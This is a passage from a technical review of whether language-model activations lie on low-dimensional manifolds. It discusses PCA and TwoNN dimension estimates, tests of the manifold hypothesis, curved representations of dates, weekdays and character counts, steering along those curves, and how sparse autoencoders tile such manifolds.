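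This dominant direction can hold over 99% of a layer's variance, but it carries little of the text's meaning. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers to recognise sentiment, topic and emotion from a text's average activation. Mean accuracy ranged from 79% to 86% across eight models, and removing the first component changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Classifiers using only the first component reached 38% to 40%, not much better than guessing. Outside that direction, 64 principal components left between 34% (Pythia-70M) and 74% (Pythia-6.9B) of the variance unexplained.

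Some researchers report much lower linear dimensions. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) finds that 30 components account for 40% to 90% of the variance in six models whose activations have around 5,000 coordinates, and suggests that language models can be mapped onto a low-dimensional subspace. But the analysis pools tokens from all layers, so some of the variance is between layers. It also uses only prompts that have a model infer a task from worked examples (in-context learning). These prompts are much more alike than passages of ordinary text.

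The change across layers is also uneven. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) finds that later layers need fewer components than early ones. The final layers in Li and Subramani's results mostly follow this pattern, but Llama and OLMo need more components to explain 90% of the variance in the middle than at the start. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) finds that a single direction dominates one early layer in Qwen2.5-3B and two middle layers in Gemma-3-4B. In those layers, a rule based on explained variance selects only 2% to 27% as many dimensions as a rule based on cosines.

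### Intrinsic dimension estimates

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) provides the clearest support for a low-dimensional manifold. Mabrok ran six models on Wikipedia passages, recorded the activation at every token, and applied TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) to about 1,800 activations per layer. The peaks below exclude the input embeddings.

| Model | Coordinates | TwoNN, peak | MLE, peak | MLE, final layer |
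|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

In every model, the estimates rise from the first layer to a peak in the middle layers and then fall. Mabrok interprets the rise as the model combining information from the context, and the fall as compression towards a prediction of the next token. Mabrok also stresses that the TwoNN peak stays near 20 across the models while the number of coordinates nearly triples. But all six models processed the same kind of text, and every estimate used about the same number of points, so a shared bias could also make the peaks similar.

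Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied 28 models whose activations have between 768 and 4,096 coordinates. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and simple reasoning tasks, and kept only the activation at the last token of each prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of these activations with TwoNN, MLE and the extension of TwoNN to farther neighbours, and most estimates fell between 5 and 37.

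The pattern across layers depended on where in each layer Joshi and colleagues measured. A transformer layer contains a small feed-forward network, and the layer adds that network's output to a running total called the residual stream. The dimension of the feed-forward outputs rose to a sharp peak and then fell, while the dimension of the residual stream changed more smoothly. The peak often came at or just before the layer where the model's answer became accurate. They treat this as a correlation, not as evidence of a cause.

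These figures don't show whether all activations lie near one low-dimensional manifold, because the prompts vary so little. One of the tasks asks for the sum or product of two numbers, the first from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. Apart from the choice of operation, the prompts differ only in those two numbers. Low-dimensional activations at the last token would therefore be unsurprising, even if the layer's activations across all inputs had hundreds of dimensions. The estimates also depend on what else is in the prompt, since adding worked examples lowered them at the final layer. Joshi and colleagues assumed that the activations come from a single manifold and left the possibility of several to future work.

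*Less is More* (2025) drops that assumption by estimating a separate dimension around each token. It samples 60,000 token activations from 7,000 text sequences, finds the 128 nearest neighbours of each activation, and applies TwoNN within that neighbourhood. In several datasets, the estimates vary widely between tokens, which the paper interprets as a sign that different regions have different dimensions.

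In one experiment, the average estimated dimension of the language model BERT's activations was 9.94 before training on an emotion-recognition task and about 7.25 after one pass through the training data. It then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit. *Less is More* treats such changes as meaningful but the values themselves as useful only for comparison, so an average near 10 is weak evidence that BERT's activations are ten-dimensional.

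### Could an estimate of 20 hide 100 dimensions?

Suppose that 50 concepts are active in every activation, each varying independently in two dimensions. The activations then have 100 intrinsic dimensions, five times the peak TwoNN estimates Mabrok reports. Those estimates rule out this case only if TwoNN would return a higher number for such activations from only 1,800 points.

In a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in each of 100 directions, two typical points are about 14.1 apart, and the nearest of 1,800 points is about 11.4 away. Because the nearest neighbour is about 80% as far away as a typical point, TwoNN measures the cloud's overall shape more than its local dimension. A rough calculation puts its estimate a little under 50 instead of 100. A million points would raise the estimate only to about 60, and reaching 80 would take over ten trillion points.

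A Gaussian cloud with about 27 dimensions of equal variance gives a dimension estimate of 20 from 1,800 points. A small sample alone therefore doesn't explain an estimate of 20 for a cloud with 100 such dimensions.

However, concepts are unlikely to influence an activation equally. If the variance of the $k$-th of the 100 directions is proportional to $1/k$, the same calculation gives an estimate of about 32. If it is proportional to $1/k^2$, the estimate is about 14. All 100 directions still vary independently, but neighbours are so far apart that the weaker directions contribute little to the distances between them. An estimate near 20 is therefore compatible with 100 intrinsic dimensions whose variances fall at a rate between $1/k$ and $1/k^2$.

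The estimate is also compatible with a real 20-dimensional manifold, so it does not distinguish between the two. It is evidence against a cloud that varies about equally in a hundred or more directions. For complicated clouds, TwoNN estimates from small samples are better read as rough lower limits on the dimension, provided noise does not inflate them, while PCA counts are closer to upper limits. For a typical middle layer, these limits leave a range from about 20 to a thousand or more dimensions.

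### A statistical test on token embeddings

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) designed a test that can reject the manifold hypothesis, which a dimension estimate cannot do. They applied it to token embeddings, the fixed vectors a model uses to represent the tokens in its vocabulary before it processes any context.

The test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance $r$ of a given token. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, this count should grow in proportion to $r^d$ while $r$ is small. On a flat sheet, for example, doubling $r$ quadruples the count. A plot of the count's logarithm against $\log r$ should therefore be a straight line with slope $d$ at small $r$. The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for a token if the slope changes significantly at a radius where a manifold of limited curvature should have a constant slope. Robinson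 and colleagues used a significance level of 0.001 and corrected for the number of tests.

They also tested the weaker hypothesis that the embeddings form a *fibre bundle*. A thick rope, for example, is three-dimensional at scales smaller than its thickness but looks one-dimensional at larger scales. Under this hypothesis the slope may decrease as the radius grows, so only a significant increase counts as a violation.

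| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fibre bundle rejections, smaller / larger radii | Median dimension, smaller / larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

In each model, the test rejected the manifold hypothesis at roughly one in every 740 to 970 tokens. This low rate gives the hypothesis little support, because one genuine irregularity is enough to show that a set is not a manifold, and a failure to reject is not evidence that the hypothesis holds. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but the estimated dimension varies greatly between tokens. At smaller radii in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have estimates of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more.

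But activations *near* a manifold resemble the rope more than an infinitely thin curve, so the fibre-bundle test fits this question better. It produced at most 19 rejections in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia. The evidence against a thickened manifold is therefore much weaker than the paper's title suggests.

The rejections also depend on assumptions about the manifold's reach and the density of tokens. The reach limits how sharply the manifold can bend, and Robinson and colleagues estimated it by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. A manifold that bends more sharply than their estimate allows could still fit. Uneven density can change the slope at finite distances, even if every point lies on a flat sheet. For example, if a token lies just outside a dense cluster, the count of neighbors rises suddenly when the radius reaches the cluster.

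Some tokens are plausibly irregular for linguistic reasons. Several are words with more than one role, such as "monitor" and "affect", which can be nouns or verbs. The irregular tokens in GPT-2 can appear only at the beginning of a word, while nearly all of those in Pythia are fragments with little meaning of their own.

### From embeddings to later layers

A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, but later layers give "monitor" a different activation in each sentence, so context could separate meanings that share an embedding. Robinson and colleagues argue that context does not permanently remove the irregularities. If the set $T$ of embeddings is not a manifold, then $T^w$, the set of sequences of $w$ embeddings, cannot be a manifold for two consecutive values of $w$.

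They also prove that irregularities can survive in the model's output. Let $w$ be the length of the context, $\ell$ the number of coordinates, and $d$ the dimension of a manifold that contains all the embeddings. For a generic transformer, the outputs for $m$ successive tokens contain an undistorted topological copy of $T^w$ if

$$\frac{2wd}{\ell}<m\leq w.$$

For Mistral, with $w=\ell=4096$ and an estimated $d$ of 48, this requires at least 97 output tokens. Pythia also meets the condition when its dimension is estimated at smaller radii, while GPT-2 and Llemma meet it only with the lower estimates from larger radii.

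The theorem is about many outputs taken together, where each output gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. It doesn't rule out that the activations at one position in one layer form a manifold. "Generic" means that the result holds for almost all transformers in the mathematical sense, so a particular trained model could be an exception.

Mabrok accepts the result for embeddings but proposes that later layers organise activations into a smooth manifold, and presents the intrinsic dimension estimates as confirmation. These estimates cannot confirm the proposal, because TwoNN would also return a moderate number for a patchwork, a tree or a Gaussian cloud. Mabrok's curvature measurements have a similar weakness, since they measure how well flat patches fit small neighbourhoods and provide little evidence about whether the patches join into one surface. It therefore remains unclear whether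 the later layers contain irregularities like those in the embeddings.

### Unions and sums

If a layer's activations lie near a union of manifolds, different kinds of input could lie near pieces of different dimension, perhaps a 5-dimensional piece for dates and a 30-dimensional one for dialogue. The spread of local dimension estimates in *Less is More* is consistent with this. So is the distribution of local dimensions in GPT-2's embeddings, which has at least three distinct peaks according to Robinson and colleagues.

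*Less is More* fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on a collection of dialogues and compared local dimensions before and after. The average fell by 1.19 standard deviations for new dialogues from the same collection, but changed by no more than about 0.1 for Wikipedia and Reddit text. This is further evidence for a patchwork, whose dimension can change in one region and not another. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so a change in its true dimension would have affected all three kinds of text. However, training may only have made some directions too weak for TwoNN to detect, without changing the true dimension.

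In Bhalla and colleagues' working model, activations lie on a sum of manifolds. This is a different structure, because the dimensions of the active concepts add. If the same 50 two-dimensional concepts were always active, and no two combinations gave the same activation, all the activations would lie on a single manifold, but its dimension would be 100, which is not low. If the active concepts change from token to token, the activations lie on a union of such sums.

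*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) finds that transformers can represent separate parts of their input in separate factors, which offers some support for sums. The models it studies, one of which has only four layers, are far simpler than Llama or Gemma.

We can partly distinguish a union from a sum by holding one concept fixed. In a sum, this should reduce the dimension by that concept's dimension and leave the other concepts free to vary. In a simple union, restricting the inputs to one piece should remove all the other pieces. TwoNN is poorly suited to this comparison if the dimension is high, because a change from 100 to 98, for example, would be much smaller than the estimator's bias.

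Delisle and Tan used PCA for a cruder test, comparing a fixed set of 64 components with 64 chosen separately for each activation. Outside the first component, choosing them separately reduced the unexplained variance from 34–74% to 21–64%, so the directions needed differ between activations. This would be true of a union, a sum or a single curved manifold, whose tangent directions change from place to place, so the comparison is evidence only against a small flat subspace.

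### Untrained networks and random data

A low dimension might come from the text or the network's architecture rather than from what the network learned. Comparing a trained network with one with random weights can separate these explanations. Delisle and Tan made this comparison with PCA, giving the same articles to Pythia-160M and three randomly initialised copies of it. The table shows the share of variance along the first principal component.

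| Activations | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 3.8–4.6% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

Training therefore creates the dominant direction in the middle layers. In the untrained network, the top direction still has 4% to 5% of the variance, far more than the 0.13% it would have if the variance were spread equally over all 768 directions. This is probably because even a random network gets some low-dimensional structure from the word frequencies in its input. If every token has a random embedding and one token makes up 5% of the text, that token alone creates a direction with about 5% of the variance.

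The comparison covers one small model and only the leading components, so it does not show whether training lowers intrinsic dimension. None of Mabrok's experiments includes an untrained network. Joshi and colleagues come closer to testing this, using arithmetic prompts to follow Pythia models through training. The rise and fall in dimension across layers emerged during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. But this result is about how dimension varies across layers for narrow prompts, not its overall level for varied text.

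Li and Subramani found that 37 components account for half the variance in GPT-2's first layer and 402 account for 90%. This spectrum is somewhat flatter than one in which variance falls as $1/k$ over all 768 coordinates. For 1,800 random Gaussian points with the $1/k$ spectrum, the earlier calculation gives a TwoNN estimate of nearly 60, three times Mabrok's peak for GPT-2. The comparison is rough because the two studies chose their tokens differently, but it suggests that real activations have more local structure than their linear spectrum alone would produce.

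That structure need not be a manifold. In 1,800 tokens of English, "the" may appear about a hundred times, and its activations probably form a cluster in many layers. The nearest neighbours of one "the" are then mostly other "the"s. Clusters of different sizes and densities make the distances to the first and second neighbours more uneven, which lowers the TwoNN estimate even if each cluster has many dimensions. Sampling each word once would remove much of this effect.

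## Do the activations for a single concept trace a curve or surface?

The evidence for a curve or surface is much better for single concepts than for whole layers. For dates, years, character counts and several other ordered concepts, activations lie in order along a bent curve once researchers isolate the part that encodes the concept. But data with almost no structure can produce similar curves. For the days of the week, the best-known example, recent experiments favour seven separate points over a continuous loop.

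### Concepts as metric spaces

To check whether activations trace the shape of a concept, we first have to define that shape. Modell and colleagues define a concept as a *metric space*, a set of values with a distance between each pair. The years of the twentieth century form a line, with distance $|x-y|$. The days of the year form a circle, with distance measured the shorter way around. The values in a hierarchy form a tree, with distance measured along its branches. A concept that can only be present or absent is a single point.

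Their *continuous correspondence hypothesis* is that the part of an activation that encodes the concept, rescaled to length 1, is $\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is a continuous map that gives each value $z$ its own point on the unit sphere. As with the feature map in the latent metric space model, compactness of the set of values makes $\varphi$ a homeomorphism onto its image. A line of values becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points.

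A homeomorphism can stretch distances unevenly, so Modell and colleagues add a hypothesis about distance. For nearby values, the cosine similarity of two points should depend only on the distance between their values:

$$\cos\left(\varphi(z),\varphi(z')\right)=g\left(d(z,z')^2\right),$$

where $g$ is smooth and $g'(0)<0$, so that similarity falls as distance grows. They prove that a path of length $L$ through the concept then becomes a path of length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,L$ on the manifold. This resembles the isometry for locally stationary kernels, but it applies to any compact metric space and involves no random functions.

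We again prove this by adding up short steps. A step of length $d$ becomes a step of length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$, with an error of at most $Kd^2$ for some constant $K$. If we cut the path into $n$ equal steps, each error is at most $K(L/n)^2$, so the errors total at most $KL^2/n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

For a one-dimensional concept, a match between path lengths can be almost uninformative. Any curve of finite length matches a line exactly if we measure the concept's values by their position along the curve. The match is informative only if the researcher chose how to measure the distance between values before seeing the curve.

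For a finite set of values, such as the days of the week, both hypotheses hold trivially if each value has its own point, because every map from a finite set is continuous and we can define "nearby" so narrowly that no two values are nearby. A finite set also has no continuous paths to measure.

### Colours, dates, years, months and days

Modell and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn colour names and dates into text embeddings, in which a single vector of 3,072 numbers represents a whole text. They removed weakly saturated and very bright colours, names that did not obviously refer to a colour, and some outliers. After PCA, the remaining colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow and orange. The dates from 1 January to 31 December also formed a loop.

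In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, a group of SAE atoms isolates the years of the twentieth century, and the points for these years form an open curve that bends through three dimensions. To check whether the points follow the order of the years, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured its distance along these links from the average point for 1900. The Kendall correlation between this distance and the year was 0.97, so only about 1.5% of pairs were in the wrong order.

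Distances along the curve did not at first match the differences between years, because recent years were further apart on the curve than early ones. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year by $\log(2019-\text{year})$, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the correlation between distances along the curve and distances between years was 0.99. The close fit is some evidence because the formula is simple, but they chose the formula after the plain difference in years had failed to fit.

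The dates are better evidence for an isometry because their correlation of 0.97 is based on the ordinary distance around the year. For colours, Modell and colleagues call an isometry only "weakly plausible".

They also report that distances usually matched only after projection to a few dimensions, although the discarded components often had clear structure. They suggest that similarity between texts is richer than these simple distances capture. They often had to remove wrong links from the neighbour graph by hand, because even a few can create shortcuts across the manifold.

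The data for months and days are SAE-filtered activations from layer 8 of Mistral 7B. Earlier two-dimensional plots of the same data looked like plain circles, but adding a third component shows that the loops also bend up and down. This evidence consists of plots, and because there are only twelve months and seven days, it shows the arrangement of points, not a continuous curve.

### Curves from the statistics of text

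Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words appear near each other. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word from these frequencies alone. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear close together. The model approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries

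$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

An entry is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance.

For two months, the entry depends mainly on the time between them. January and March, for example, should have about the same entry as June and August. This symmetry determines the eigenvectors. If $M_{ij}=C(i-j)$ for the twelve months, where $C$ repeats every twelve months and is the same in both directions, then

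$$\sum_{j=1}^{12}C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12}=\lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12},\qquad \lambda_k=\sum_{m=1}^{12}C(m)\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by a cosine or sine wave returns the same wave, scaled by $\lambda_k$. Each month's coordinates are therefore cosines and sines of its position in the year, with amplitudes proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. The four-term circle had the same form, with the correlation kernel in place of word statistics.

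Karkada and colleagues find that the entries for months and for years fall roughly exponentially with the time between them. Slow waves therefore have the most variance, so the first two principal components for months form a circle and later ones add ripples. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components vary slowly across the map, as expected for a curved sheet. The predictions fit word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and resemble the activations of large language models, although the proofs cover only word embeddings.

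The circle of months does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from a co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words of Wikipedia's vocabulary, then computed word vectors with 1,000 coordinates. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which has another meaning). Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" preserve the circle. The corresponding eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words that vary with the season, so changing the 144 month–month entries barely affects the eigenvectors.

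Exponential decay does not fit Modell and colleagues' hypothesis about distance. If the cosine is $e^{-d/s}$ for some scale $s$, the squared distance between nearby points is about $2d/s$ instead of a multiple of $d^2$. If a path of length $L$ is cut into $n$ equal steps, the distances between successive points then add up to about $\sqrt{2nL/s}$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases. The curve would therefore be too jagged to have a finite length. Keeping only the slowest waves smooths it, which might be another reason Modell and colleagues needed to project their data.

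If text statistics alone can produce a circle, finding one doesn't show that the model computes with it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts by base-10 addition, even though it also represents them in a circle.

### Could PCA create the curves?

PCA produces smooth arcs even from a random walk, in which each point is the previous one plus an independent random step. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard*, the first component of such a walk tends to account for at least $6/\pi^2$, or about 61%, of the variance in any number of dimensions. For a long walk in many dimensions, the $k$-th component is a cosine wave with $k$ half-cycles and accounts for about $61\%/k^2$ of the variance. Since $\cos2u=2\cos^2u-1$, plotting the second component against the first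 gives a parabola. If the walk must return to its starting point, the first two components give a circle.

Finding that a few components capture most of the variance is poor evidence of special structure. Six components capture about 91% of the variance of a random walk, only slightly less than the 95% they capture for Gurnee and colleagues' character-count activations.

Ripples also cannot show whether training arranged the curve to separate values more clearly or copied it from patterns in the text. Gurnee and colleagues explain ripples as the best way to keep many values distinguishable in few dimensions. In their toy model, points around a circle are similar only to their neighbours, and projecting them onto five dimensions produces ripples. But Karkada and colleagues get ripples from word statistics.

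A random walk could even pass the path-length test. In many dimensions, its steps have nearly equal lengths, so distance along the walk is proportional to the number of steps.

The objection undermines conclusions drawn from smooth shapes and small numbers of components, but not the finding that activations change gradually with the concept. The evidence for that finding is the order of the points. PCA does not receive the dates or years as input, and if activations for different dates were unrelated, they would form a simplex with no natural order. Their calendar order therefore shows that neighbouring dates have similar activations. We built this similarity into the random walk but not into the network, so observing it there tells us something about how the network represents dates.

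### Prompts, averages and filters

Another objection is that researchers use templates, averages or SAE filters to remove everything except the concept before looking for a curve. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representation are well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. The same applies to claims about curves.

Modell's Manifold Probe avoids templates and SAE filters. It takes activations $x_i$ with known concept values $z_i$ and looks for a function $f$ of the concept that a linear function of the activation can predict. Apart from penalties on large weights and on wiggly functions, it minimises

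$$\sum_i\left(f(z_i)-w^\top x_i-b\right)^2,$$

with $f$ scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It then looks for further functions $f_2,f_3,\dots$ that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A separate regression finds the direction $u_k$ that goes with each function, and the estimated manifold is $\hat\varphi(z)=\sum_k f_k(z)\,u_k$.

Modell applied it to Llama 2 7B, using the songs, films and books described earlier and 17,381 places in the United States. Modell fitted the functions on half of each dataset and tested the predictions on the other half. For release dates, the most predictable function in every layer was almost the year itself. Rotating the first five functions in layer 16 made each one pick out a period of about a decade, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44 on works in the test half. For places, many of the rotated functions picked out individual states.

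These results show that individual activations contain information about time and place across varied inputs. The modest $R^2$ values also show that individual works scatter widely around the curve. The test is weaker evidence of continuity, because the penalty on wiggly functions would produce a smooth curve anyway. Modell notes that the method can need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models.

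Gurnee and colleagues also used varied text, wrapping ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged activations to draw the curve, but also trained classifiers to predict the character count from single-token activations, with a typical error of about 5 characters. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* uses the same setup on other models and finds SAE atoms whose responses rise and then fall with position in the line. Model size alone did not determine how well a model predicted line breaks.

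Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of context most directly. They took 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in a day of the week and recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activation at that word. In the plane of the weekday circle, activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the days overlapped heavily.

They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the seven days separated clearly. So most of the scatter came from context moving all seven points together, as would happen if each activation were the sum of one part for the day and another for everything else. The test is somewhat biased toward this result, because it uses the activation at the weekday itself, where the word's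 identity has a strong influence.

### Steering along a curve

None of these tests shows whether the model uses the curve. Causal interventions can, because they change the activation and leave the text alone.

Character counts are the strongest case. Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading dimensions of the count curve from an early layer and compared this with removing the same number of random dimensions. Removing the count dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They also took a line with 42 characters and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. This changed whether Claude 3.5 Haiku broke the line, even when they changed only six dimensions.

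They also found how the model uses the bend in the curve. Certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line's width. The inner product of the points for the count and the width is then largest when the count is slightly below the width, so a large inner product indicates that the line is nearly full. If both quantities lay on straight lines through the origin, their inner product would grow with the count and have no such peak.

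Modell steered Llama 2 7B's answers about release dates by adding $100\,\hat\varphi(z)$ to the activation at the end of a title. This made years close to $z$ more likely, especially in layers 8 and 14, but had no effect from layer 20 onwards. The factor of 100 makes the added vector far larger than the curve, so the experiment tests the direction towards each year more than movement along the curve.

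When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B between the average activations for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly. The outputs also changed gradually in tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code or describing a temperature in words.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared curved and straight paths in the same model. They asked the model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the model's output probabilities. The table shows how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve, and how far the outputs deviated from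 that curve during steering.

| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also searched for activations that would move the outputs along their natural curve. In all four tasks, the resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were.

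The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because seven points in order around a loop can be only one, two or three steps apart. If the steps are roughly equal on both curves, the correlation will be close to 1. The steering comparison is also biased towards the curve, because a curve from Monday to Thursday is built to pass through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. Outputs that move through the days in order are therefore little evidence about the parts of the curve between those averages.

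Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar result for surfaces. They assigned arbitrary words to the 25 positions of a square grid and gave the model a long random walk across it. The average activations formed a curved sheet, and distances along it had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs. Steering along one direction of the sheet changed the model's horizontal position on the grid and left the vertical position almost unchanged.

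*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies a continuous quantity, the mean of a probability distribution that the model has to match. Steering along the curve for means between 300 and 700 kept the outputs closer to the intended distributions than steering in a straight line did.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A network's output always changes continuously along a continuous path, so a gradual change does not show that the points in between are meaningful. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested how evenly the output changes by moving activations at constant speed around the weekday loop in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. In layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered, the change was much smoother, probably because little computation remains before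 the output.

They also measured how strongly a small change in layer 2 affects layer 28. The effect was weakest in seven regions around the loop, one for each day, which extended outwards like spokes. Earlier research suggests that networks are less sensitive to small changes around activations that occur naturally, so the pattern points to seven separate states. However, Gupta and colleagues caution that the causes of low sensitivity remain unclear. The output scores for weekday names explain only part of the pattern.

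If the loop were continuous, the gaps between days might represent the time of day. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in 2025 that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's activation towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this, but found that exact clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", shifted the activation by similar amounts.

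Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering by the same amount in a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside that plane.

Even when a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the spoke for one of the days rather than falling in the gap between them. When the two days were equally likely, the activation was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty.

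These results apply to a concept with only seven values, so they don't rule out continuous curves for other concepts. Character counts are also whole numbers, but the classifiers' error of about 5 characters is several times the gap between neighbouring counts. Even allowing for imperfect classifiers, the activations for 42 and 43 characters probably overlap, whereas those for Monday and Tuesday separate once the effect of context is removed. At the resolution of the model's representation, then, character counts form a continuous curve, unlike days of the week.

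## What do sparse autoencoders reveal about manifolds in activations?

Researchers already knew which concepts to look for when they found curves for dates, years and character counts. An SAE needs no labels, so it could in principle find concept manifolds that nobody has thought of. But its atoms are straight directions, so it has to combine several to represent a curve. In practice, SAEs spread a concept over many overlapping atoms, and which atoms they use depends partly on the random initialization.

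### Covering a circle with flat pieces

An SAE never gives an atom a negative weight, so the weighted sums of $K$ given atoms form a cone, a flat $K$-dimensional wedge with its tip at the SAE's fixed offset. Two atoms at right angles, for example, produce a quarter of a plane. Different activations use different atoms, so the SAE approximates the point cloud with a huge number of these wedges.

Suppose a concept's manifold is a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The SAE can reconstruct it exactly with four atoms, pointing both ways along each axis, because every point on the circle is a weighted sum of the two neighbouring atoms it lies between. Three atoms would also do, but two would be enough only if the weights could be negative, which the SAE doesn't allow.

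The SAE could also place many atoms around the circle, each active only for nearby points. If $N$ atoms are evenly spaced and only the nearest one is active, the average squared error is about $\pi^2/(3N^2)$. If the two nearest are active, the reconstruction is exact and the two weights sum to $\tan(\pi/N)/(\pi/N)$ on average.

| Atoms around the circle | Variance missed with one active atom | Average total weight with two active atoms |
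|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.006 |

Extra atoms therefore help even though four already reconstruct the circle perfectly. They can lower the penalty by up to 21% in an SAE with a sparsity penalty, and they let an SAE with a fixed number of active atoms use one for the circle instead of two. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with a sparsity penalty on points from a circle and saw the loss fall gradually in this way as they added atoms.

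### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues define success for an SAE using their working model, in which an activation is a sum of points on a few concept manifolds. An SAE *captures* a manifold if one fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error, and the group has no more atoms than the manifold has linear dimensions. The same atoms are then active everywhere on the manifold, and only their weights change.

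The alternative is *tiling*, in which different atoms cover different regions of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call it *shattering* if the regions barely overlap, for example, when 24 atoms cover a circle and one is active at a time. They call it *dilution* if several redundant atoms are active at each point and no compact group accounts for the whole manifold, for example, when six of the 24 are active at a time.

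An SAE can reconstruct activations equally well in all three cases, but some cases are easier to interpret than others. With capture, a researcher can see the curve by plotting a few weights against each other. With dilution, the curve exists in the joint activity of many atoms, so a researcher can't detect it by examining any single atom.

### When the right atoms win

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when capture should occur. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap in the dictionary, meaning the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Suppose that a manifold lies in a flat subspace of $k$ dimensions, that some $k$ atoms span exactly this subspace, that the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold to within $\lambda$, and that

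$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

Then an idealised method of choosing weights for this dictionary captures the manifold, with an error of at most a constant times $\lambda$.

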